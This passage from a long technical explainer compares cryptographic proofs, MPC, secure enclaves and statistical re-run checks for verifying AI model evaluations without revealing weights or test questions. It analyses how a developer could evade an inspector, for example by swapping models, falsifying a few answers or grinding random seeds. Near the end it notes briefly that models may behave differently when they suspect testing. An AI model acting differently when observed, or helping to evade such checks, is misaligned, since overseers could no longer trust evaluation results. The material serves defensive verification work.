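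They tested Arc with three servers on models of up to 85 million weights. The largest was a version of BERT, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it. Training this model jointly for one pass through its data took 5.4 days, and Arc's checks added 11 minutes. The SHA-3 method would have added 1.1 days, and a third method, which commits to each number separately, would have added 16 weeks. They estimated the longer times from shorter runs. A customer's receipt for one prediction takes up 720 bytes with Arc and 11 GB with the third method.

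For a single prediction, Arc's checks take between a few seconds and a few minutes, at least ten times as long as the prediction itself. But the servers can check the weights once and keep the shares for later questions, so a test with 500 questions would need only one check of the model.

### What it costs for a language model

The models in these audits had between 47 and 85 million weights. In 2023, a three-party system called PUMA took five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model with 7 billion weights, according to its developers. Das and colleagues report that each further token took 164 seconds.

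The largest model run with full cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion weights in 2022 and 13 billion in 2024. The largest was still 13 billion in July 2026, when Das and colleagues completed their collection, apart from two models with qualifications. One has 16.4 billion weights but uses only about 2.8 billion for each token. The other has 70 billion, but the system that ran it encrypts only part of the calculation. Some ordinary models now have more than a trillion weights.

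The table shows the figures that Das and colleagues compiled for models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and their projections for a model with 70 billion.

| System | Method | Time per token | Data exchanged per token | Projected time per token, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, 2023 | MPC, three parties | 164 s | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes |
| SIGMA, 2024 | MPC, two parties and a dealer, on GPUs | 23–38 s, plus preparation | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s, plus preparation |
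| BumbleBee, 2025 | MPC and homomorphic encryption, two parties | 832 s | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS, 2025 | Homomorphic encryption, on four GPUs | 52 s, in batches of 32 | – | 7.6 minutes, in batches of 32 |

An unprotected 70-billion-weight model takes only tens of milliseconds per token, so the projected slowdown is a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The projections extrapolate far beyond the largest model measured, and Das and colleagues trust them only for the order of magnitude. For systems measured at only one large size, they also had to assume how running time grows with model size.

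The table can't be used to rank the systems, because they assume different numbers of parties and SIGMA's time leaves out the preparation. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems they surveyed and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable. Those results were comparable because one team had deliberately rebuilt the other's system, but the two teams still disagree about whether the user's own preparation counts towards the total time. In another survey, *SoK*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead reran representative systems under the same conditions.

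Some faster schemes shuffle the data or divide the model between computers instead of using heavy cryptography. Das and colleagues report that attackers recovered the weights from a shuffling scheme and the users' inputs from a divided model. An inspector would therefore be unwise to treat such schemes as faster substitutes for MPC.

### Computing time and network traffic

An MPC protocol may be slow because of computation, data transfer or delays in waiting for the other party to reply, and each cause has a different remedy.

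PUMA ran on a fast local network that carries 20 gigabits a second. Sending its 2.1 GB per token takes less than a second at that speed, so the computers spend most of the 164 seconds on other things. At 100 megabits a second, a more ordinary internet speed, sending the data would take 168 seconds and roughly double the total. SIGMA depends even more on a fast network. Its 12 to 19 GB would take 16 to 25 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second, although the published time for the whole calculation is well under a minute.

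SIGMA's keys are an even bigger burden. The dealer has to deliver up to 419 gigabytes of keys for one pass through the model. Over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second link, this takes about six minutes, compared with 38 seconds for the pass itself. For a 70-billion-weight model, Das and colleagues project 1.4 terabytes of keys and about 20 minutes to deliver them.

The third kind of delay comes from waiting for replies, and extra bandwidth doesn't reduce it. Lycklama and colleagues ran their tests on a local network with a round trip of half a millisecond and on a simulated long-distance network with a round trip of 80 milliseconds. A protocol that needs 1,000 exchanges in a row would wait half a second on the first network and 80 seconds on the second.

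Homomorphic encryption largely avoids these delays, since the inspector can send one encrypted message and wait for one reply. NEXUS works this way, but it requires much more computation. It is also efficient only with a full batch, because a single request takes about 28 minutes per token, nearly as long as a batch of 32.

### How a test differs from a chat

Most of these systems are meant for people who want to chat with a model, or send it a medical record, without revealing the text to the provider. A chat user sends one question at a time, often from far away, and expects an answer within seconds. An inspector knows all the questions in advance and can wait days for the score, so a required batch size of 32, which is awkward for a chat service, is no obstacle for a test with 500 questions. The two sides can also agree to put their computers in the same building or connect them by a fast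 link.

A test demands more in other respects. The chat user worries mainly about a provider that reads the question, whereas the inspector must also worry about a developer that falsifies the answer or enters the wrong weights. A test therefore needs protection against active cheating and a check that the weights match the published commitment. Most published speeds include neither. The weights must also stay secret. Das and colleagues found that 49 of the 62 systems protect both the weights and the input, though the architecture and the length of the text usually remain visible.

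Suppose the 500 questions are multiple-choice, so each answer is a single token, and one pass through the model takes as long as in the published measurements. On a 13-billion-weight model, SIGMA would need about five hours for the passes, plus about 50 hours to deliver 210 terabytes of keys at 9.4 gigabits a second. BumbleBee, which needs no dealer, would take just under five days on a model in the same size range. Long questions would increase both times. Protection against active cheating would too, and if it slowed BumbleBee as much as it slowed PrivFair's image network, the five days would become about five weeks. An inspector who planned ahead could accept that wait, and could shorten it by dividing the questions among several pairs of computers.

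With long answers of 1,000 tokens each, the test requires 500,000 tokens. On one set of machines, that would take SIGMA about 220 days and BumbleBee about 13 years. FlashProve can prove the same number of tokens from a much larger model in little more than an hour, but only if the developer sees the questions.

Extra machines help less here than with zero-knowledge proofs. A prover can check a finished answer in a single pass because it already has the text. In a joint calculation on secret questions, the model has to write the answer one token at a time while everything is still hidden, because each token depends on the ones before it. Even with a separate pair of machines for every question, a 1,000-token answer would take SIGMA over ten hours, not counting the keys, and BumbleBee almost ten days. An agent that writes a million tokens during a task would need more than a year with SIGMA.

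## How do secure hardware and sampled checks compare?

Secure enclaves hide data even from the machine's owner. So far, only tests run in enclaves have protected both a company's proprietary language model and an outsider's secret questions. The developer sends in the weights, the inspector sends in the questions, and the model runs at close to its normal speed. No MPC protocol can match that speed, but with an enclave both sides have to trust the chip and the software on it.

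### What remote attestation proves

Before sending in anything secret, each side needs to know what the enclave will do with it. Remote attestation gives them a signed report of the software that is running. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure along these lines:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
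2. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes a fingerprint of the next layer before starting it, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test.
3. The chip signs a report containing these fingerprints, a new number chosen by whoever asked for the report, and a public encryption key created inside the enclave.
4. The developer and the inspector each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on.
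5. If everything matches, they encrypt their data so that only this enclave can read it, and send it in.

The new number in step 3 prevents anyone from passing off an old report as current. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key while the enclave runs, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read the weights or the questions, even by examining the memory chips.

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. If the agreed program lets an administrator log in remotely, the administrator could change it after the chip has signed the report. Both sides therefore need to examine the source code. They also need to check that this code matches the fingerprint, which they can do if everyone who builds the program gets exactly the same file.

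The two sides have to trust the chip maker, which holds the keys behind the certificates and supplies some firmware that outsiders cannot inspect. They also have to trust that the cloud operator, which has physical access to the machine, won't collude with the chip maker. And they have to trust every layer of the enclave's software, because a flaw in any layer could expose the secrets.

Software flaws are a practical problem for secure hardware. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in an enclave service for WhatsApp users, eight of them serious enough to let an attacker bypass the privacy protections. In one case, the system loaded some settings after computing the fingerprint. An insider could have used those settings to change what the software did, and the attestation would still have looked correct.

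### A rehearsal with public data

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out an enclave evaluation with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations. The test involved no real secrets. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's questions.

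Each side first supplied a mock version of its model or dataset, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher could use these to write the evaluation code without seeing the real ones. Both sides then reviewed the code, checked the attestation and gave their approval. The real model and questions went into an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, and the enclave shut down after returning the results.

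The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Most of that time went into agreeing on what to run, while moving the data, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would matter to a company with an unpublished design.

### The test of Gemini

The 2026 pilot used real secrets, with Google DeepMind supplying Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret prompts, designed to draw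 out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and graded them. An inspector in the running example could therefore reuse the same 500 questions next year, but would also see all 500 answers and whatever they reveal about the model's weaknesses. In the general design, the enclave can also grade the responses and release only a score.

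Either side can rent the enclave. The side that rents it can switch the machine off but gets no other privilege. Both sides check the attestation, upload their code and data, and review each other's code. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved it, then sends the result to the recipients they agreed on.

Reviewing the code is awkward because the developer's code for running the model may itself be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues address this by letting the developer black out parts of it. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two matrices, that cannot send data out. An evaluator can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

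The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Gemini's software uses proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Outsiders also can't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because they require private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report.

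Google therefore developed the model, ran the cloud and took part in the verification. The argument that a chip maker and a cloud operator would have to collude is less reassuring when the cloud operator is the company under test. The arrangement still protects well against test questions slipping into training data by accident. An inspector worried about a deliberate attempt to get the questions could be more confident if another company ran the cloud and someone independent verified the attestation.

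The technical report puts the loss of speed at less than 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, not the pilot, and the report gives no scores or running times. The test ran on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. Larger models need many GPUs working together, and the team has not yet extended the method to them. The 2024 pilot's organisers warned that the timing of messages between these GPUs could reveal information about the model.

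Some evaluators want to study a model's internal activity as well as its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, would let them do this inside an enclave without seeing the raw weights. It concludes that the hardware is ready, but someone still has to build and test the software for the evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes a gap between the secure auditing that is possible and what organisations use.

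### A public record of the score

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to show the public that the model in use is the one that passed, which neither pilot was designed to do. An enclave computes fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the test questions, runs the test and signs a statement that ties the fingerprints to the score. The statement goes into a public log. Later, the developer runs the model for customers in another enclave, which starts only if the weights match the fingerprint in the log. Each customer gets a signed statement linking their question, the answer, the model and its score.

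This addresses the Volkswagen scenario, in which a company tests one model and sells another. It also lets a developer test a smaller, rounded version of a model. The enclave can do the rounding and certify which original it used, though the score applies only to the rounded version.

The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, using an enclave without a GPU on Amazon's cloud. The accuracy figures below are for MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

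| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but their prices imply about 48 times. The lower figure matches the four-core machine without an enclave. Accuracy was lower on the CPUs because of coarser rounding and a shorter text limit. The differences among the three CPU runs came from random sampling.

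At the enclave's speed, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about three days and cost $29. The unprotected GPU would need 41 minutes. A GPU enclave would take only slightly longer than that if NVIDIA's figure holds, although Schnabl and colleagues expected a practical GPU version to have an overhead of around five times. SIGMA, the GPU-based MPC system, would need 220 days for answers of that length.

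In this prototype, Amazon supplied both the enclave technology and the cloud. To rely less on one vendor, the two sides could repeat the test on several kinds of enclave. An attacker would then have to break all of them to fake a score, but the secrets would be less safe, because breaking any one would expose them.

### A trusted model as the auditor

An enclave can also run a language model as the auditor. An inspector might want to know whether a company's internal records show that it trained on a forbidden dataset. The company won't hand over the records, and a simple program may be unable to interpret them. Researchers have therefore proposed running an open model inside an enclave to read the records and answer an agreed question. Both sides can examine the model beforehand.

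The two sides first sign a plan that fixes the records to check, the instructions to the model and the form of the answer. If the enclave can release only "yes" or "no", each run discloses at most one bit of information, whatever the model does. A longer answer is more useful but could leak secrets. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that runs on an Intel enclave and an H100, with attestation for both chips. A second model, from a different company, monitors and paraphrases the main model's output.

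Attestation can show that the agreed model processed the records with the agreed instructions, but not that it interpreted them correctly. Because the model is open, a dishonest company can practise on its own copy until it finds wording that misleads it. An honest company may need to appeal against a false alarm, but allowing repeated appeals could let a dishonest one keep trying until a version passes. The answer will also be wrong if the company does its forbidden training elsewhere and leaves out those records, so human inspectors would still have to visit and check that the enclave receives the real records.

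### Running the model again

An inspector who has the weights can check an answer by running the model again, without proofs or enclaves. But a mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because numerical noise can also change the answer. Adding numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order depends partly on how busy the computer is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers.

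*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Rounding errors mostly affect small activations, so every 32 tokens the provider records only the 128 largest values in the final layer and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The verifier runs the model over the finished text in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it, and counts how many of the 128 values fail to match.

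The test allows up to 38 mismatches. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28, while runs with secretly altered instructions had at least 67. TOPLOC also told four models apart, the largest with 70 billion weights, without error. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes its use in training a model on computers that the organisers did not control. The checks ran up to 100 times as fast as the work being checked, and the organisers could save more time by checking random batches and penalising anyone who failed.

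Ong and colleagues contrast this with zkLLM, which they say would need 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer and 18 days to check it. The comparison is unfair to zkLLM because the first figure counts the time to commit to the weights for every token, although the prover commits only once, and the second uses proving time instead of checking time.

Matching activations show that the model processed a text, but not that the model generated it. In the running example, a developer could write the correct answers by hand, run the genuine model over them and produce fingerprints that pass the check. Karvonen and colleagues address this by checking the choice of each token. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, but if the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they should nearly always get the same token. In the researchers' experiments, more than 98% of tokens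 matched.

When the provider's token differs from the verifier's, the verifier checks how far apart their scores are. Suppose that, after adding the shared random numbers, the verifier's scores are 7.31 for "big" and 7.30 for "large". Rounding could easily explain why the provider chose "large", but it almost certainly could not explain the choice of a word that scored 4.20. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

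This method, Token-DiFR, reliably detected a model with weights rounded to 4 bits within 300 tokens, but needed thousands to detect subtler changes. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needed only two tokens to detect the same rounding. Like TOPLOC, however, it cannot show who wrote the text. Differences between computers that run the model correctly can also hide small changes. With one model on mixed hardware, the standard version of Token-DiFR could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting.

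All these methods give a statistical guarantee. The verifier sets a threshold that honest runs rarely cross, and misses any change that stays below it. The verifier also needs the weights, so Karvonen and colleagues say outsiders can use DiFR only on open models. A company can use it to check its own service. Neither method hides the questions from whoever runs the model.

Exact comparison would remove the need for a tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce a model's output bit for bit, even for different types of NVIDIA chip. To do so, the verifier has to know the provider's hardware, software and weights, and how the provider divided the work among chips. It also has to know how many requests the provider was processing together, which changes from moment to moment.

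### Opening a random part of a run

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that doesn't require the verifier to have a copy of the model. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights before running the model, then commits to every intermediate value afterward.

The verifier then picks one value in the output at random. The developer reveals that value, the values in the previous layer that went into it, and the weights that connect them. If the previous layer's values are 4 and 3 and their weights are 0.5 and 2, the weighted sum should be 8. The verifier checks the sum, picks one of the previous layer's values at random, and repeats the check one layer back until it reaches the question.

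The method is fast because the developer proves nothing about the rest of the run. For a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The lightweight proof is larger, about 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB for zkLLM.

It also reveals some of the weights. Judging by the size of the proof, each path reveals roughly 800,000 of them, or about one in 9,000. One path for each of 500 questions would reveal up to about 6% of the model. Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to hide the weights but have not yet implemented any.

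The method uses cryptographic commitments but detects cheating only with some probability. It relies on the observation that models that behave differently also have different intermediate values, so a path from the wrong model should fail somewhere. In the experiments, the method distinguished the Llama 2 chat model from its base model, and attempts to forge intermediate values failed over about 3.5 million path checks.

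This is good evidence against a provider that swaps in another model, but a dishonest provider could tamper with a run more subtly. If it alters one value in a layer of 4,096, a single random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against every kind of false answer from a language model as an open problem. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampling to proofs of individual layers, for models with up to 70 billion weights. It also notes that a committed run can contain false calculations outside the part the verifier checks.

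### When a few false answers are enough

Checking a sample works well if the cheating affects many answers, but a developer may need to falsify only a few to reach a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 475 out of 500, the model gets 470 questions right, and the developer falsifies five answers to make up the difference. If the inspector picks 50 answers at random and checks each one perfectly, they have only a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, they have to check about 225.

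*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a study of tampering with rounded models, proves the general rule that the number of checks needed grows in proportion to N/m, where N is the number of parts and m is the number that someone has altered. If only one part is altered, the verifier has to check nearly everything. Sampling is therefore better suited to monitoring a service that answers millions of questions than to certifying that a model narrowly passed a test. If the test has 500 questions, an inspector can check every answer.

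### The methods side by side

The table assumes that each method works as designed. The MPC entry leaves out systems that protect only part of the calculation, and a model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

| Method | What the inspector and developer must trust | Hidden from the inspector | Hidden from the developer | Type of guarantee | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
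| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software | Weights | Nothing | Cryptographic | 400 billion weights |
| MPC | Cryptographic assumptions and, in some protocols, a dealer or servers that don't collude | Weights | Questions, and answers if the parties wish | Cryptographic, but usually only if both sides follow the protocol | 13 billion weights |
| Secure enclave | Chip maker, cloud operator and enclave software | Weights | Questions and answers | Depends on hardware and reviewed code | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size unpublished |
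| Opening a random path | The commitments, and experimental evidence that false runs look different | Weights outside the opened paths | Nothing | Statistical | 7 billion weights |
| Comparing activations or tokens | The verifier's copy of the model and its threshold for noise | Nothing | Nothing | Statistical | 70 billion weights |

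## What can a valid proof still leave unproved?

If a proof that the committed model answered 480 of the 500 questions correctly is flawless, the inspector can be certain that the developer holds weights with the fingerprint h, and that the stated calculation on those weights gives 480 matches with the answer key. *zkLLMPoT* describes an accepted proof in equally narrow terms, as establishing the value of a stated measure on stated texts. Whether the result shows that the model knows chemistry or is safe to sell depends on choices people made before anyone computed the proof.

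### The score belongs to a rounded copy

Most provers work with integers, so a proven score of 480 is usually the score of a rounded copy of the model. Some published rounded copies are almost identical to the original, but others are useless.

Copies of small models usually perform about as well as the originals. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve proves the answers of GPT-2 and Gemma 3 without any significant loss of accuracy. Wang found that NanoZK's lookup tables left perplexity unchanged in models of GPT-2's size. Copies of larger models can also perform well. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a system for outsourcing a language model's matrix multiplications, reports perplexity within 0.04% of the original for two Qwen models, though one of the originals was already stored in an 8-bit format. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers measured how often the copy's most likely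 next token differs from the original's, but did not test the model's abilities.

| System | Model | How close the copy came |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | No significant loss of accuracy |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 scale | Same perplexity |
| Maverick | Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | Perplexity within 0.04% |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | Different most likely token at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions, on two sets of texts |
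| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Different most likely token at 13.7% of positions, perplexity 8.3% higher |
| Sable | Two Qwen3 models | Within 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics |

A small gap in the score can hide larger differences in the answers. If the original gets 480 questions right and the copy gets 472, the copy may have missed 20 questions that the original got right and correctly answered 12 that the original missed.

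Good results on a small model are weak evidence about a large one. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* simulated the rounding in nine models, then replaced functions such as exponentials with tables of 65,536 rows. GPT-2's perplexity barely changed, but perplexity rose about 32-fold for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and more than 1,000-fold for Llama 3.1 8B, which makes the altered copy useless.

In several of these models, the damage came from one function, the inverse square root used to rescale intermediate values. At one point in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the inputs to this function ranged from 0 to about 65,000, so neighbouring rows of its table were about 1 apart and two thirds of the inputs rounded to 0. Giving this function alone a table with about 17 million rows brought the perplexity of all four affected models back to within 0.2% of normal. Enlarging the tables for every function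 would waste proving time. For GPT-2, enlarging just two other tables to that size raised the proving time from 103 to 266 seconds.

A developer who wants a high score has an incentive to avoid a damaged copy. The inspector should worry more about tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is a pass and a copy could pass because bad rounding damaged it. Solberg says that anyone who deploys such a system must also report the copy's accuracy relative to the original. For Sable, Solberg traced about a third of the loss to the 8-bit rounding of the values that attention compares. In the two Qwen3 models, a better choice of scale for those values removed 53% and 23% of the gap in perplexity without increasing the computation needed for the proof.

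Some developers change the model further to save time. Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, in *TeleSparse* (2025), remove some of the weights of image classifiers before proving. This cuts the prover's time and memory by roughly half to two thirds and lowers accuracy by about 1%. Xia and colleagues argue that every such shortcut should come with an explanation of why the guarantee users care about still holds. They also warn that a valid proof of inference does not show that a large model was run.

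Proving the original floating-point model would avoid the problem of the copy, but it would take far longer. For the Qwen model with 14 billion weights, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* estimates that proving the main matrix products of one layer for one token would take 34 hours, compared with 95 seconds for integers. All 48 layers would take about 67 days.

Song instead checks random samples of the floating-point run that the customer actually received, allowing for rounding error. This proves a weaker statement, because with the default settings a response can pass even if just under half of the computation is wrong or just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Song chose these limits to catch a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, which would affect nearly everything. Lowering both limits to 10% would raise the number of random checks per response from 315 to 2,073. Even 10% would be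 far too loose for an inspector who needs to know whether a model got 475 answers right or 474.

### Questions the model has seen before

On a 500-question test, a model that gets 90% of unfamiliar questions right would score about 480 instead of 450 if it had memorised 300 of the answers, and a proof of the higher score would still be valid.

If the developer commits to the weights before the inspector reveals the questions, it can't tune the model to those questions. This works only if the developer commits to a single model, because a developer that had published fingerprints of twenty models could test them all on the questions and report only the best result.

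The commitment does not rule out that the model was already trained on the test questions. Public tests stay online for years, and copies, translations and worked solutions can end up in training data by accident. Committing first therefore helps only if the questions are new or the inspector has kept them secret. Even new questions may closely resemble old ones, since test writers often borrow from earlier tests.

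Besides the average loss described earlier, a proof can include other signs of memorisation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* includes a case study of Min-K%, a measure based only on the tokens in a text to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. An unfamiliar question usually contains a few tokens that are hard to predict, such as a name or an unusual number. If even the least expected tokens have fairly high probabilities, the model was probably trained on the text. This evidence is only statistical. A new question written in stock phrases also gets high probabilities, and a model that learned the answer from a paraphrase may still give low probabilities to parts of the exact wording.

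### Prompts, tools and luck

A developer who has committed only to the weights can also change the rest of the setup after seeing the questions. The same model can score quite differently with better instructions, more time to reason, a calculator or a different way of choosing tokens, so the statement being proved has to fix all of these.

Solberg's statement for Sable is unusually complete. Besides the fingerprint of the weights, it includes:

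- the full text that the model reads, with any instructions the provider added
- the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its tokens
- the maximum length and the tokens that end an answer
- a random number from the client, which goes into the seed for the model's random choices.

Without the rule about endings, any opening part of a valid answer would also be valid, so a provider could cut "Yes, but only under supervision" down to "Yes" and still prove it. The verifier also has to see any hidden instructions, because adding them to a question changes the input. The lookup tables and other constants are part of the calculation, so they also need a fingerprint published by a source other than the provider.

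According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof under the default policy checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the text. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the most likely choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as if it were a complete, shorter reply. An inspector who wanted proofs of 1,000-token answers would need the optional policy.

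Companies often want to keep their models' instructions secret, so Song's system commits to the instructions along with the weights. The public can then check that the same instructions applied in the test and in later use, without being able to read them. The first version does not cover user-chosen sampling settings or text written by other models, such as summaries of hidden reasoning. It also does not show whether a tool's output was true or whether the model itself limited its reasoning.

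Solberg notes that a provider that cannot choose the seed could still refuse to answer until the client's random number leads to a seed it likes. If a model had a one in five chance of passing on any run, it would have an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. Clients can count refusals, or send the random number only after the provider has committed to answering. The problem disappears if the model always picks its most likely token.

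A proof can fix the settings of an evaluation without showing that they were good ones. If it proves that a model failed a test of dangerous abilities, it shows only that the model failed with the instructions and tools used in that test. The model might do better with better instructions, and the proof puts no limit on how much better.

### From a score to the property that matters

Even with new questions and fixed settings, a score of 480 out of 500 is only an estimate of the model's success rate. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on the whole pool is about 94% to 97%, so the true rate could be slightly below the 95% that the pass mark is meant to represent. The proof guarantees the result on the sample but does not reduce this uncertainty.

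Rare failures are a bigger problem. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 has a 61% chance of giving none in a test of 500 requests, but it would give about 1,000 a day in a service that handles a million daily requests. The rounded copy may also be unable to make some of the original's mistakes. When Sable samples at random, it cannot choose a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the most likely one, whereas an ordinary model occasionally does.

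South and colleagues call the choice of test data critical, and note that the data need not be a fixed list. In red teaming, people search for failures and choose each question based on earlier answers. The developer can prove those answers afterwards in the same way. South and colleagues also use the image decoder described earlier, which turns a short list of numbers into a face, as an example. An inspector could ask for proven images from a regular grid of such lists, then look for undesirable faces or see how the model groups people by race. This covers the model's range more evenly than a sample of typical inputs, but only for models with few enough inputs to cover.

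A valid proof doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A model can pick the right answer about a chemical reaction from four options and still give poor advice to someone in a laboratory. It can also refuse 500 plainly dangerous requests and then comply with one that is phrased less plainly. Psychologists and test designers address this by comparing scores with other evidence of the same ability. A proof can make the scores trustworthy, but people still have to decide whether they support the conclusion. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, a concern the UK AI Security Institute raised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

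*AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the results are no longer valid if the developer runs a modified version of the model. Challenges can help expose the modification, but they cannot show whether the change made the model better or worse at the task. A developer that updates its model every month would need either a new test each month or a convincing reason why the old result still holds.

### What the results give away

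A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the truth of the statement being proved, so a developer has to consider what the statement itself reveals. A single score reveals much less than a full list of answers, but several scores together can reveal results for individual questions. If the developer proves a score of 480 on all 500 questions and then 479 on the first 499, anyone can work out that the model got the last question right. If the developer did this with each question left out in turn, an inspector could work out every question the model got right or wrong.

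Every proof in that series would be zero-knowledge. The leak comes from the number of overlapping requests the developer agreed to answer, so the two sides would have to settle in advance which scores the inspector may ask for. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" reduces the leak, since leaving out one test question rarely changes the result unless the model is close to the pass mark.

The check for memorisation can also reveal more than a developer wants to disclose. The same kind of figure that an inspector uses to find out whether the model has seen a test question can be used by an outsider to find out whether it has seen a particular book or medical record. A developer might be willing to prove the figure for 500 test questions but not for any text that someone sends.

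The service that runs the model can also leak information. Song's list of what anyone using the proposed system may learn includes the number of hidden reasoning tokens and how often the service reused stored work. An inspector who saw the number of reasoning tokens for each question could guess which questions were hard for the model. Song also requires that a proof's size and arrival time not depend on secrets. Without that rule, a late proof might reveal a long chain of hidden reasoning.

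Combining requests from different customers in one proof can reveal one customer's prompts and answers to another. To check one of Sable's combined proofs, the verifier needs every prompt and answer in the batch. Solberg therefore recommends combining only requests from the same customer, or giving the proof to an auditor who is entitled to see the whole batch.

Most proofs also reveal the model's architecture. A competitor could learn from it which design choices worked, but not the values of the weights. South and colleagues suggest that future systems could hide some details, such as the number of layers in an image network, but that this would make the proofs larger.

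### Who checks the proof software?

This section has so far assumed that the proof itself is flawless, but researchers have found flaws in proof systems and in the code that implements them. One response is to have a computer check the mathematics. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by Dalal, describes a test of this approach on VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to certain existing proof systems for about 3% more proving work. VEIL relied on thirty pages of new arguments that no outside expert had yet reviewed. Dalal used Anthropic's Claude to write proofs of the main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

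The result was strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but Dalal does not consider it a substitute for peer review. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the last, but a person still has to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the theorem matches the intended claim. A theorem about soundness is of little use to an inspector if its definition of a "false statement" leaves out the case the inspector is worried about.

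The running program has to be checked separately, as with FlashProve's unverified prover. Song's system has two verifiers, one in Rust and one in Python, so an inspector can run both and investigate if they disagree. But two programs written from the same specification can both repeat its mistakes.

Song also labels each technical claim with the kind of evidence behind it, such as a machine-checked proof, a proof on paper, a measurement or an assumption. The labels make it easier to see where an inspector or developer would be relying on trust. The system has 28 machine-checked modules, which cover soundness among other things, but the argument that its newest prover keeps the model secret is still open.

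## Could an international inspectorate rely on these methods?

An international inspectorate would have to satisfy governments that don't trust each other. Suppose several countries agree that nobody may release a powerful model widely until it has passed a test for dangerous abilities. The inspector in the running example then works for a treaty body or a rival government, and the developer's government may help it cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study such agreements in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They assume that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and developers might all collude against the inspector, which rules out many of the usual reasons for trusting a computer.

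### A warhead and a file

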